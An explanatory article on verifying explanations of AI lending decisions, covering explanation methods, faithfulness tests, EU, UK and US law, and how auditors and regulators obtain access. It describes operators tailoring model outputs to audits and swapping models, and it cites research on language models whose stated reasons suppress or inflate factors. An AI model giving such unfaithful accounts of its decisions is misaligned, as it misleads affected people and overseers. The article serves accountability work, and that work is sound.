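# How independent parties can verify explanations of AI decisions without trusting one operator

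## What an explanation claims, and who has reason to doubt it

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. Most of these systems use machine learning. A developer fits a model to past cases, and the model turns the details of a new case into a score or a yes or no. An explanation of such a decision is a statement of why the model gave that output for that person. The law often requires the organisation that made the decision to supply an explanation. That organisation usually writes it too, and the person who receives it has nothing to compare it with.

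### A refused loan and the parties to it

Suppose a woman applies to a lender for a loan. She earns £30,000 a year and has held her current job for eighteen months. The lender passes her application and credit file to a model, which estimates the probability that she will repay at 0.58. The lender's cut-off is 0.65, so it refuses the loan and sends her a letter giving insufficient income and length of employment as the reasons.

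Those may be the reasons. The decision may also have depended mostly on her postcode, someone may have mistyped her income, or the lender's staff may tick the same two boxes for everybody. She cannot tell which of these is true from the information she has.

The operator is the organisation that runs the AI system, issues the decision and supplies the explanation, which here is the lender. It wants few disputes and a secret model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists some respectable motives for secrecy, namely trade secrets, other people's privacy and the risk that applicants who understand the system will game it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out a less respectable one. An applicant could use the model's real workings to prove discrimination in court, so a bank has an incentive to give a reason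 that nobody can contest.

The applicant, or affected person, wants a reason she can use. Wachter and colleagues say it should help her understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change before she applies again. A false reason does none of these, and it wastes her money and time if she acts on it, since she may spend two years raising an income that did not cause the rejection.

An auditor is a body outside the operator that tests the system or its explanations. Auditors want access, but they have not always got it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists cases in which companies repeatedly delayed promised data or never provided it. It also lists a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. The regulator, a public authority with legal power to demand evidence and impose corrections, needs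 evidence that can support enforcement. Findings that the lender can dismiss as a quirk of the auditor's method are of little use to the regulator.

The remaining party is the developer, which built the model and wants to keep others from copying it. The lender and developer may be the same organisation or separate ones. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same arrangement for grant applications, where the agency may run its own model or buy the service from a separate company. A lender that rents its model may never have seen its internals, and can then sign a false reason in good faith.

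The other parties also have interests at stake. The applicant gains from a higher score and might overstate her income, and an auditor might want the lender's business next year.

### Five kinds of explanation

The lender could have explained its refusal in several forms, and each asserts something different.

| Kind | The lender's line to the applicant | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Reason code | "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested." | Income did not count against her |
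| Feature weights | "Against you: income 0.09, length of employment 0.03, existing debts 0.01." | Near her case, changes in income barely move the score |
| Counterfactual | "With an income of £45,000 you would have received the loan." | The model still gives a refusal at £45,000, all else unchanged |
| Rule | "We refuse applicants who earn under £45,000 and have under two years in their job." | The model approves people like her who fit the rule |
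| Written rationale | "Repayments would take a large share of your income, and your job is recent." | The text has no connection with what moved the score |

Reason codes are the oldest and least detailed form of explanation. A US lender can take them from a list in the sample refusal notices in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. Choosing the closest entry does not satisfy the notice requirement if the lender used a different factor. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as the reason when the applicant's residence was too short. The lender therefore claims only that the factor played a part in the decision.

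A counterfactual is a stronger claim. The £30,000 and £45,000 figures come from Wachter and colleagues, who define a counterfactual as a statement that the model returned one score because certain inputs had certain values, and would have returned another score had those inputs differed and all others stayed the same. Anyone who can run one altered application through the model can test it. However, it leaves out every other change that would also have worked. For example, another six months in the job might have been enough, and the applicant might have much preferred to know that.

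Feature weights usually come from a method that somebody applies after the model has given its output. The best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. To explain the refusal, LIME generates a large number of invented applicants who resemble the real one, with somewhat different incomes, debts and so on, and puts each through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum g, using only a few inputs, so as to minimise

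Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the lender's model, z runs over the invented applicants, and π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the real case, so that near neighbours count for most. The coefficients of g are the explanation. It is a local explanation: a simple rule or set of weights meant to describe the model near one person's case, with no promise about anyone else's. Ribeiro and colleagues add that if the model bends sharply even close to that case, there may be no weighted sum that describes it well.

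LIME needs only black-box access, which is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access means being able to inspect and run the model itself, including its weights (the numbers set by training). Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, also describe grey-box access, which covers the levels between these two, and outside-the-box access, which covers documents, training data and the results of internal tests.

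Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and holds that its results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee seems too strong, because a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on just those cases, as Casper and colleagues note. The results would then misrepresent how the system behaves outside the audit. The guarantee holds if the model that answers the auditor is also the one that scores customers, and somebody has to establish that separately.

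### Why the lender's own reasons are weak evidence

Many of these methods were developed for settings in which everyone wants the same thing. An engineer who runs LIME on her own model to find a bug has no motive to fool herself. For *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues brought together 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. They concluded that organisations used explanation methods for debugging and hardly at all to inform outsiders. One participant doubted that an after-the-fact explanation could be trusted to reflect what happens in the model.

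*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. Whoever explains a refused loan, the paper's stock example, must therefore choose a method, its settings and often a set of people to compare the applicant with. A lender whose interests oppose the applicant's can choose whatever combination yields the reason hardest to contest. The paper concludes that an examiner with enough access to test those reasons would do better to ignore them and test the decisions directly.

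Their experiments show how much explanations of the same decision can vary. They applied four explanation methods to the same model and the same person in a public income dataset, and got markedly different weights. One method gave a large share to the first input, while another gave the most weight to the ninth. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, a common type of model allowed more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. In a toy example with two population groups, changing only the comparison set shifted the weight almost entirely from one input to the other. The choice of model also matters, since two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions for a set of diabetes patients could still yield different weights for a patient on whom they agreed.

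These are small public datasets and no lender took part, so the results show how much discretion a lender has but not how often lenders abuse it. They still show that the use of a recognised method is not enough reason to believe an explanation.

The advice to ignore explanations is harder to accept. Testing decisions directly suits an auditor who wants to know whether the lender treats women worse than men. It does little for one applicant who wants to know whether she was £15,000 short and, if so, why. The lender also has less discretion over its explanation if it must fix its method, settings and comparison set before it sees her application. She can reasonably ask whether the lender's specific claims are true, but someone has to list those claims first.

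### Five claims in one letter

A lender that refuses a loan and gives reasons makes five claims, most of them implicit. Any of them can be false while others are true.

The record claim is that this input produced this decision, meaning that the model received an income of £30,000 and eighteen months of employment and returned 0.58. If a software fault left the income field blank, or someone changed the file after the applicant complained, every later test uses an application the model never scored. To check this claim, a party needs a copy of the input and output that the lender could not have altered since the decision.

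In the model claim, the lender implies that it used the approved model both to make her decision and to generate the explanation, and that it uses the same model for everybody. Yadav and colleagues describe how each part can fail: a lender can score with one model and explain with another, switch models for selected applicants, or replace the model after the audit. Secrecy makes all of this easier. Evidence for the claim must show that the lender used one particular model for her decision, her explanation, and everyone else's decisions, so her case alone cannot provide it.

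The lender makes a procedure claim if it states that it computed its reasons with LIME, using 5,000 invented applicants and a certain definition of "near". LIME draws its invented applicants at random, so results can differ between runs even when the lender is honest, and a lender could run it forty times and publish the result it liked best. Checking the claim means repeating the computation with the same settings and random draws, or obtaining proof that the lender carried it out as stated. Cryptographic techniques can provide such a proof without revealing the model.

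The faithfulness claim is that the stated reasons match what changes the model's output. People easily confuse it with the procedure claim, and a lender has an incentive not to correct them. LIME can run exactly as described and still return weights that describe the model badly, because the model is too nonlinear near the applicant's case. Testing faithfulness means changing the inputs and measuring how the score changes. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compares the importance that language models report for each factor with the factor's measured influence. It distinguishes two typical failures: suppression, where the reasons omit a factor that affected the output, and inflation, where they overstate a factor's influence. A lender whose model relies on postcode but whose letter mentions only income has suppressed postcode and quite possibly inflated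 the influence of income.

Faithfulness is still partly meaningful when a decision has no single true reason, because tests of faithfulness are good at catching false reasons, though much worse at certifying the best one. Two sets of weights can both be defensible, and then no test can show that one is better. But "income mattered most" is wrong if the score stays at 0.58 when income doubles, and a single query can show whether £45,000 would have been enough.

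The last claim, the justification claim, is that the reasons are lawful and true of the person. Wachter and colleagues observe that a counterfactual describes only what a belief depends on, and the belief need not fit reality; their example is somebody who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. A lender could score applicants by star sign, record the sign correctly and explain the decision faithfully, and still not be justified in refusing anyone on that ground. The justification claim also fails if the applicant earns £38,000 but her credit file lists £30,000, even though the record claim holds because the model did receive £30,000. Her payslip would show the error, which no amount of access to the model would reveal.

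The applicant cares most about this last claim. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes justifying the result to the affected individual the primary aim of explaining a decision. The technical methods mainly address the other four claims.

### What stays on trust

Checking reasons without trusting one operator means dividing the trust among parties who can each test part of what the others assert. Because their interests differ, they have no common motive to let a false reason through. The applicant knows her income and can keep a copy of what she submitted. A developer independent of the lender can confirm which version of the model it delivered, an auditor can run tests, and a regulator can compel the lender to produce its logs.

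Every check leaves some residual trust, which is what a party must still take on someone's word after the check has passed. Suppose an auditor recomputes the explanation on a copy of the model and gets the same weights. This confirms the procedure for that copy, but the auditor still relies on the lender's word that the live system runs the same model. If the developer confirms the version, the applicant relies on the developer, who wants to keep the lender as a customer.

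The number of checkers is therefore a poor guide to how much they have established. Three auditors who all work from the lender's log will all miss an error in the log. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) makes this point with a formal model of audits of AI agents. In the model, adding auditors built on the same technology lowers the chance that the panel misses a fault, but never below a certain level. The paper proposes a protocol in which the parties write down who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each of them, so that a third party can check their answers against contracts and payment records.

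Bordt and colleagues doubt that any such arrangement can take all discretion away from an organisation that runs a black box. Even if the lender opens its code and training data, it has still chosen the data, the inputs and the type of model, and an examiner would need a lot of staff and money to question those choices. They argue that a regulator unwilling to leave the lender any discretion must forbid the black box and require a model simple enough to read. They concede that they know of no research on how these simpler models perform when the parties' interests conflict.

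## What each party needs to see, and what the law lets it demand

Lawmakers in the EU and the United States have let lenders keep their complicated models but have given outsiders unequal rights to information. An applicant can demand an explanation but has little means of checking it. A regulator can demand nearly everything but may have nobody able to test what it receives, and an auditor often has no right to demand anything.

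### What the applicant needs

The applicant needs to know whether her letter describes what happened and whether she could realistically have got a different answer. She could learn much of this from a copy of the inputs as the model received them, her score, the cut-off, and the model's score for one or two altered versions of her application. The inputs would show her a mistyped income, and the score for an altered application would show whether £45,000 would have been enough. She does not need the model's weights, which she could not use. But she needs some reason to believe that the lender took these items from the live system, and her legal rights do little to provide one.

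In the EU, her rights come from the main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about her. Article 15(1)(h) adds "meaningful information about the logic involved" when the organisation makes a decision covered by Article 22, meaning one that significantly affects her and rests solely on automated processing. One of the GDPR's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. If the law allows such a decision, she can usually ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the result.

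The phrase "meaningful information" could mean anything from a sentence to a copy of the software. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the fullest interpretation so far in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment. Dun & Bradstreet (D&B), which sells credit assessments, had scored her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the score. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

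D&B lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at her score. CK then asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to make D&B comply. The city refused because it considered that D&B had done enough, although D&B had told her nothing new since losing the case.

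CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court noticed that the explanation did not match the decision. The information D&B had given CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but according to the profile behind the refusal, she could not pay €10 a month. D&B seems to have explained a different result from the one that led to the refusal, so its explanation failed on the record claim or the model claim before the question of whether its reasons were faithful could arise.

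The Vienna court thought only an expert could say what D&B ought to disclose, so it appointed one. The expert asked for four things: the data about CK that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different people receive the same value (an age band, for example). So that CK could verify all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. She could then have checked whether other people's scores fitted the formula too.

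The EU Court of Justice, which did not adopt the expert's list, reads Article 15(1)(h) as letting CK demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Merely handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not satisfy this, nor does describing every step in detail. The judges reasoned that the right exists so that she can contest the decision, which she cannot do without understanding it. A lender that sent the loan applicant every weight in its model would therefore not have explained its decision.

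The judgment also allows the Vienna court to accept a counterfactual as a sufficient explanation, in which D&B tells CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the loan case, the sentence about £45,000 would be such a counterfactual. However, the judgment does not require anyone to test the counterfactual on the model, and it lets the lender choose which change to report.

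### Who checks the secret material

Austrian law normally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law does not permit such a general exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see.

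This takes the decision about secrecy away from the lender. It is much less clear whether it subjects the explanation to any test. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to determine if the explanation was accurate, and whether an authority or court could verify it for her where secrets stood in the way. The formal answers cover the form an explanation must take and who balances the interests. On accuracy, the judges referred to CK's separate right to ensure her personal data are correct. A false explanation still breaks the law, since it does not describe the procedure "actually applied", but the judgment gives no method for discovering that it is false.

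If a judge does receive the secret file, an expert can recompute CK's score with a spreadsheet, provided the formula adds up points for age, address and so on. The loan applicant's case is harder because the lender used a machine-learning model. The judge would need someone able to run it, the exact inputs from the day of the refusal, and evidence that the model in the file is the one that scored her. A lender could mislead the judge by supplying a different model that produces acceptable decisions, and a judge reading documents would not notice.

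The Austrian record is not encouraging either. The city of Vienna accepted an explanation that appeared to contradict the decision it was meant to explain, and the court needed an expert to work out what to ask for. Five years and four months passed between CK's first court victory and the EU judgment, and the case then went back to the court in Vienna.

Without an expert, a court is independent of the lender but can verify little beyond the paperwork. A neutral expert appointed by the court can verify the explanation itself, provided the court's order covers a working model and the original record as well as documents. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets judges restrict documents to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. A court hearing a credit case might use a similar arrangement, if its procedural rules allow, and let the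 applicant's expert examine the model under a duty of confidentiality.

The loan applicant borrows in pounds, so UK law would probably govern her request. The UK's version of the GDPR has a similar right of access, and British courts may take the 2025 judgment into account but need not follow it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's Article 22 with rules that allow more automated decisions but keep a person's rights to contest them and obtain human intervention.

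### When a person signs the refusal

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender can have an employee approve each refusal and then claim that the article doesn't apply because a human decided.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on that score. The applicant can then question the agency, as CK did with D&B. A lender that scores applicants itself has to show that its employee really considers the cases.

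The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, goes further on paper. It calls the operator a "deployer" and the developer a "provider", and it treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many systems used for hiring and public benefits. Under Article 86, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human took the decision, so long as that person relied on the system's output. After the D&B judgment, its main use is likely to be in such cases, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 86 does not say how anyone would check the explanation.

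The date when the right becomes usable is also uncertain. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postpones the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It defers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, so Article 86, which is in a different chapter, kept its original start date of 2 August 2026.

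The right has formally applied since August, but a lender has two arguments against it. The first is that the rule classifying credit-scoring systems as high-risk has been postponed, so the lender can claim that no such system is legally high-risk yet. The second, which could last much longer, is that under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A lender that introduced its model in 2026 could stay outside the Act for as long as it avoids a significant redesign. Lenders retrain such models on new data, and somebody will have to decide whether that counts as a significant change.

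The AI Act did not change the GDPR articles. The Omnibus amends the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission made a separate proposal on data law that would reword Article 22 and let organisations refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. It can change these rights only if Parliament and Council adopt it.

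### Drivers who asked together

The purpose of an access request mattered to drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, who sued in the Netherlands with the support of a drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data. Some had lost their accounts after Uber's systems flagged them for fraud. Others wanted to know how software allocated rides, set fares and rated them. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour in their three cases.

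Uber said its staff had reviewed the fraud cases. The judges were not persuaded that this review had been much more than symbolic, so they treated the dismissals as automated decisions that Uber had to explain. They also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding the main factors behind the decisions. Ola had to give drivers information about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it kept on them.

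The companies had also argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they wanted material for a dispute and for collective use. The court held that people need not give a reason for an access request, and that a further motive does not make it abusive. The ruling also matters to refused borrowers, because a hundred of them could each request their own data and pool what they receive, although a small or lopsided pool would limit what the statistics could show. The Commission's proposal could weaken that position if organisations came to treat collective fact-finding as an improper purpose.

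The rulings let each driver obtain his or her own data but gave the group no right to the group's data, and the companies still decided what to extract and how to describe it. A later EU directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, partly addresses this problem for platform workers, but borrowers have no equivalent. The directive gives workers' representatives information about automated systems and lets them bring in an expert of their choice, whose reasonable costs a larger platform must pay.

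### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US law gives a borrower a right to reasons whether a person or a model refused the loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A reply that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough, as the trade association America's Credit Unions explains in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

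The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender's stated reasons to accurately describe factors it actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see why it mattered. The Bureau gives the example of the age of her car. A lender whose model relied mostly on postcode would break this rule by mentioning only income.

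But the Bureau does not require a particular method for selecting the principal reasons, and it describes two that give different answers. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. The table applies both methods to invented figures for the loan applicant, assuming the lender uses a simple points system.

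| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 21 | 1 |
| Length of employment | 12 | 17 | 5 | 21 | 9 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 27 | 2 | 31 | 6 |

If the letter gives two reasons, comparing the applicant with people who just passed yields income and length of employment. Comparing her with all applicants yields length of employment and existing debts, so the letter omits her low income. Either letter would be lawful, and the official guidance allows for this variation. Bordt and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the comparison group in their experiments. To test her letter, an applicant therefore has to know which averages the lender used, but the lender need not say so in the notice.

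If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to give her the score and a second list, naming up to four (sometimes five) key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the score and do not count as reasons for the refusal. Neither list has to include the model's inputs. To see those, she might have to sue under ECOA and use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other, and few people would do that over one loan.

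The Bureau has withdrawn some of its guidance on these notices. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists a 2022 circular on credit decisions that rely on complex algorithms, withdrawn on 12 May 2025. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, also lists a 2023 circular on the proper use of the sample refusal forms. Withdrawing these circulars, which explained the regulation, did not repeal it, and the commentary still requires accurate reasons.

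A later rule affects what an applicant can do with the true reason for her refusal. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the three major changes in the rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026. None concerns refusal notices, but one is the Bureau's position that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, meaning a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group. Even if she proves that the model marks down her postcode and that this mainly hurts one ethnic group, that effect alone would no longer violate ECOA on the Bureau's reading. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), thought it unclear whether courts would agree.

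### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it weeks before it was due to start on 30 June 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), written in May.

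Under the new law, a lender whose automated system materially influences a refusal has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell the applicant how to request the system's name, version number and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. The version number is an unusual and useful inclusion because the applicant can compare it with the version the lender later shows an auditor. If her letter concerned version 6 and the lender can produce only version 7, she knows that the auditor tested the wrong model.

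The Colorado law's other protections are weaker. The law does not itself require reasons for the outcome, although the attorney general must adopt more detailed disclosure rules by 1 January 2027. A lender may withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant, and no court or authority automatically sees what it withheld. The applicant can correct wrong data but not a score, and can ask for human review only as far as this is "commercially reasonable". A federal refusal notice can also serve as the state disclosure if it meets the state's requirements.

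Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies must usually get 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed. The privacy group EPIC objects, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, that individuals cannot sue companies for violating these rights, and that many likely users of such systems are exempt.

### What regulators can obtain

A regulator has to ask about the lender's practice as a whole. It wants to know whether the lender scores everybody with the approved model and whether the lender's letters usually give the true reasons. To find out, it needs logs covering many applicants, the history of model versions, and a working copy of the model.

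EU data-protection authorities can already get these under Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets them obtain all personal data, and all other information they need for their tasks, from the lender and from any company that processes data for it. Their staff owe a duty of professional secrecy. The Article 58 power does not depend on the AI Act or its postponed dates, so it is probably the strongest one now available against a lender in the EU.

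The AI Act adds more specific powers for market surveillance authorities, which oversee high-risk systems. For a regulated lender, this authority will normally be the financial supervisor. Under Article 74, the developer must give the authority full access to its documentation and to the data it used to train and test the system. The authority can see source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has found other checks insufficient. Article 74 does not mention trained weights. Source code shows how a model combines its inputs, but the weights determine how much £30,000 counted against this applicant, so the authority could obtain the code and still be unable to reproduce her score.

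The logs may also be inadequate. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, mainly so that developers and operators can identify risks and monitor the system. It sets detailed minimum log contents for remote biometric identification but not for credit scoring. A lender's log might therefore be lawful without recording the applicant's exact inputs or her score of 0.58. The logging duties are in the postponed part of the Act, as are the requirements that access to source code is meant to check.

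The 2024 version of the Act let public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request documentation directly from developers and operators. Under the Omnibus, they instead ask the market surveillance authority, which must grant access and, where necessary, obtain the material from the company without undue delay. This spares companies duplicate requests but makes an equality body depend on another authority's speed and priorities. If the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, the body can still ask that authority to organise a technical test of the system. This may be the applicant's best chance of an official test in the EU, since an equality body has a reason to care about her postcode.

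All of these powers are limited by how long records are kept. The AI Act will require operators to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Regulation B generally requires US lenders to keep application records for 25 months, and Colorado's period is three years. CK's dispute lasted longer than any of these periods. An applicant who expects a dispute should therefore immediately ask the lender in writing to preserve her record.

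Staff may be the tighter limit. Colorado appropriated $46,190 to carry out its new law in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the attorney general's department would need the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee. That may pay for writing rules and answering complaints, but it will not pay for many people to rerun lenders' models.

### How auditors get in

To check whether a lender's system behaves as the lender claims, an auditor needs at least to be able to submit test applications and see the scores. The auditor also needs evidence that the system being tested is the one that scores customers, as Casper and colleagues' warning about tailored outputs implies. To check one person's letter, the auditor also needs that person's inputs and the settings of the explanation method.

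No general law gives an auditor any of this. The GDPR gives rights to the person affected and powers to the data protection authority, and the AI Act gives powers of access mostly to public bodies. The AI Act also lets developers of credit-scoring systems certify their own compliance, so no outside certifier has to examine the model before a lender uses it. Some laws give auditors access in particular industries. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for the largest online platforms and search engines, but it does not cover ordinary lenders.

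Most auditors therefore depend on a contract with the lender, which raises the question of who should appoint and pay them. The contract needs to specify the level of access, require the lender to disclose any change to the model during the audit, and allow the auditor to publish findings the lender dislikes. Otherwise the lender can end the audit when it becomes uncomfortable with it. A court order is a better basis because the lender cannot withdraw it. The expert in CK's case had one. An applicant can also give the auditor whatever she obtained herself, but this covers only one case and provides no access to the system.

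Testing for discrimination, such as whether postcode stands in for ethnicity, also requires knowing the ethnicity of a sample of applicants, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The Omnibus widens an exception for detecting and correcting bias from developers of high-risk systems to the organisations that use them, and to developers and users of other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary. The exception does not mention independent auditors, so an auditor would probably have to work on the lender's behalf to rely on it.

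### What the lender and the developer need

A lender that rents its model from a developer needs to check whether the reasons it signs are true. To do this, it must know which version produced the score and be able to send that version altered applications. From 2027, Colorado will require developers to give customers the information they need for refusal disclosures, warn them of material updates, and keep version identifiers and change logs for three years. But a developer can withhold information if it notifies the lender, and the lender then owes the applicant only the details it received. If the developer withholds the version number, the lender can therefore leave it out of the disclosure without breaking the law.

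Besides protection against copying, the developer needs to know whether a complaint concerns the version it delivered or one the lender altered. In Colorado discrimination cases, courts will divide fault between developer and lender, and the developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. A reliable record of versions would therefore protect an honest developer too, so it has a reason to help with the check.

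A lender's claims of secrecy should also be tested. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula might meet all three conditions, but the applicant's own income figure probably would not. A court can therefore ask the lender to justify each item it wants to hide, instead of accepting one claim for the whole file.

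Other people's data are a harder problem. The twelve-month list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted would have helped CK verify her own score but also exposed other people's creditworthiness to her. Removing their names might not be enough to protect them if the list included addresses and dates of birth. The Court of Justice leaves it to the authority or court to see the data first and decide what to pass on.

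The table lists what each party can check under these rules, and what it can demand in order to check, assuming the lender rents its model from a separate developer.

| Party | Record | Model | Procedure | Faithfulness | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Can demand her data and score in the EU, and compare them with her own copy | Can request a version number in Colorado from 2027, but no proof | Can demand a plain explanation in the EU | May receive a counterfactual but cannot run it | Can correct her data and, in the EU, contest the decision |
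| Regulator | Can demand logs, if the lender kept them | Can demand version records, and source code in limited cases | Can demand the method and settings | Can test, if it has the staff | Can decide whether the lender broke the law |
| Auditor | Needs a contract, statute or court order | Needs the same, plus proof that the tested model is the live one | Needs the settings and random draws | Can test with black-box access | Can measure unequal treatment if it has data on protected groups |
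| Lender | Holds the log | Relies on the developer's word about the version | Knows the settings if it ran the method | Can test by sending altered applications | Must defend its reasons |
| Developer | Sees only what the lender sends it | Knows which version it delivered, but may not know which one ran | Knows the method if it supplied one | Can test its own copy | Knows little about the applicant |

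## What recipients can check by comparing their explanations

The refused applicant has only one application, one decision and one letter, and two very different models could fit all three. Suppose one model marks down low incomes and ignores postcodes, while another marks down her postcode and ignores incomes. Both score her at 0.58, and both lenders refuse her, citing insufficient income. That reason is true only for the first model. She can confirm that she earns £30,000 and that the lender refused her, but she can't tell from those facts which model it used.

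The two models would give different decisions for somebody else, or for her if her income were higher, but she has no such case to look at. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves in general that a user of a remote system cannot tell from a single explanation whether the system used a factor its owner wants to hide.

Even an honest explanation may reveal little about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) compares the set of all models of a given type that would give the applicant her decision with the set of those that would also give her explanation. It calls the explanation informative if the second set is less complex by a standard measure from learning theory. If she knows only that the model is smooth, a counterfactual is not informative in this sense.

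They conclude that such explanations give no tangible information about a complex model. The applicant could still act on a true counterfactual, but she would learn more if the lender also guaranteed how the model behaves on cases close to hers. If the lender promised that an extra £1,000 of income never moves a score by more than 0.01, she would know that £35,000 gives her at most 0.63, which is still a refusal. But the promise covers every applicant, so her own case is not enough to test it.

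### Pooling the letters

A consumer group could collect letters from many of the lender's applicants, much as the Dutch drivers sought their data together. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases such a group would need.

They define a local explanation for a person x as a pair (R_x, g_x). R_x is a region, a set of possible applicants that includes x, and g_x is a simple rule that predicts the model's decision for everyone in the region. The loan applicant's letter fits this definition if the lender writes it as a rule. The region is then everyone who earns under £45,000 and has under two years in their job, and the rule is that the lender refuses them. The Anchors method produces explanations of this form, where a range of values for each input defines the region and the rule gives the same decision throughout it.

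LIME's weights are harder to check this way. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat them as a linear rule that holds in a small ball around the applicant, but the weights alone do not show how large the ball is. SHAP, a popular method that uses game theory to divide a score among the inputs, has no clear region, and neither does a bare reason code such as "income insufficient". To test letters this way, the group needs the lender to state which other applicants each reason covers.

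The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule predicts the wrong decision:

L(E, f, x) = Pr[ g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R_x ]

Here E is the explanation method, f is the lender's model and x′ is a random applicant. If 1,000 applicants fit the rule in the letter and the lender approved 80 of them, the local loss is 0.08.

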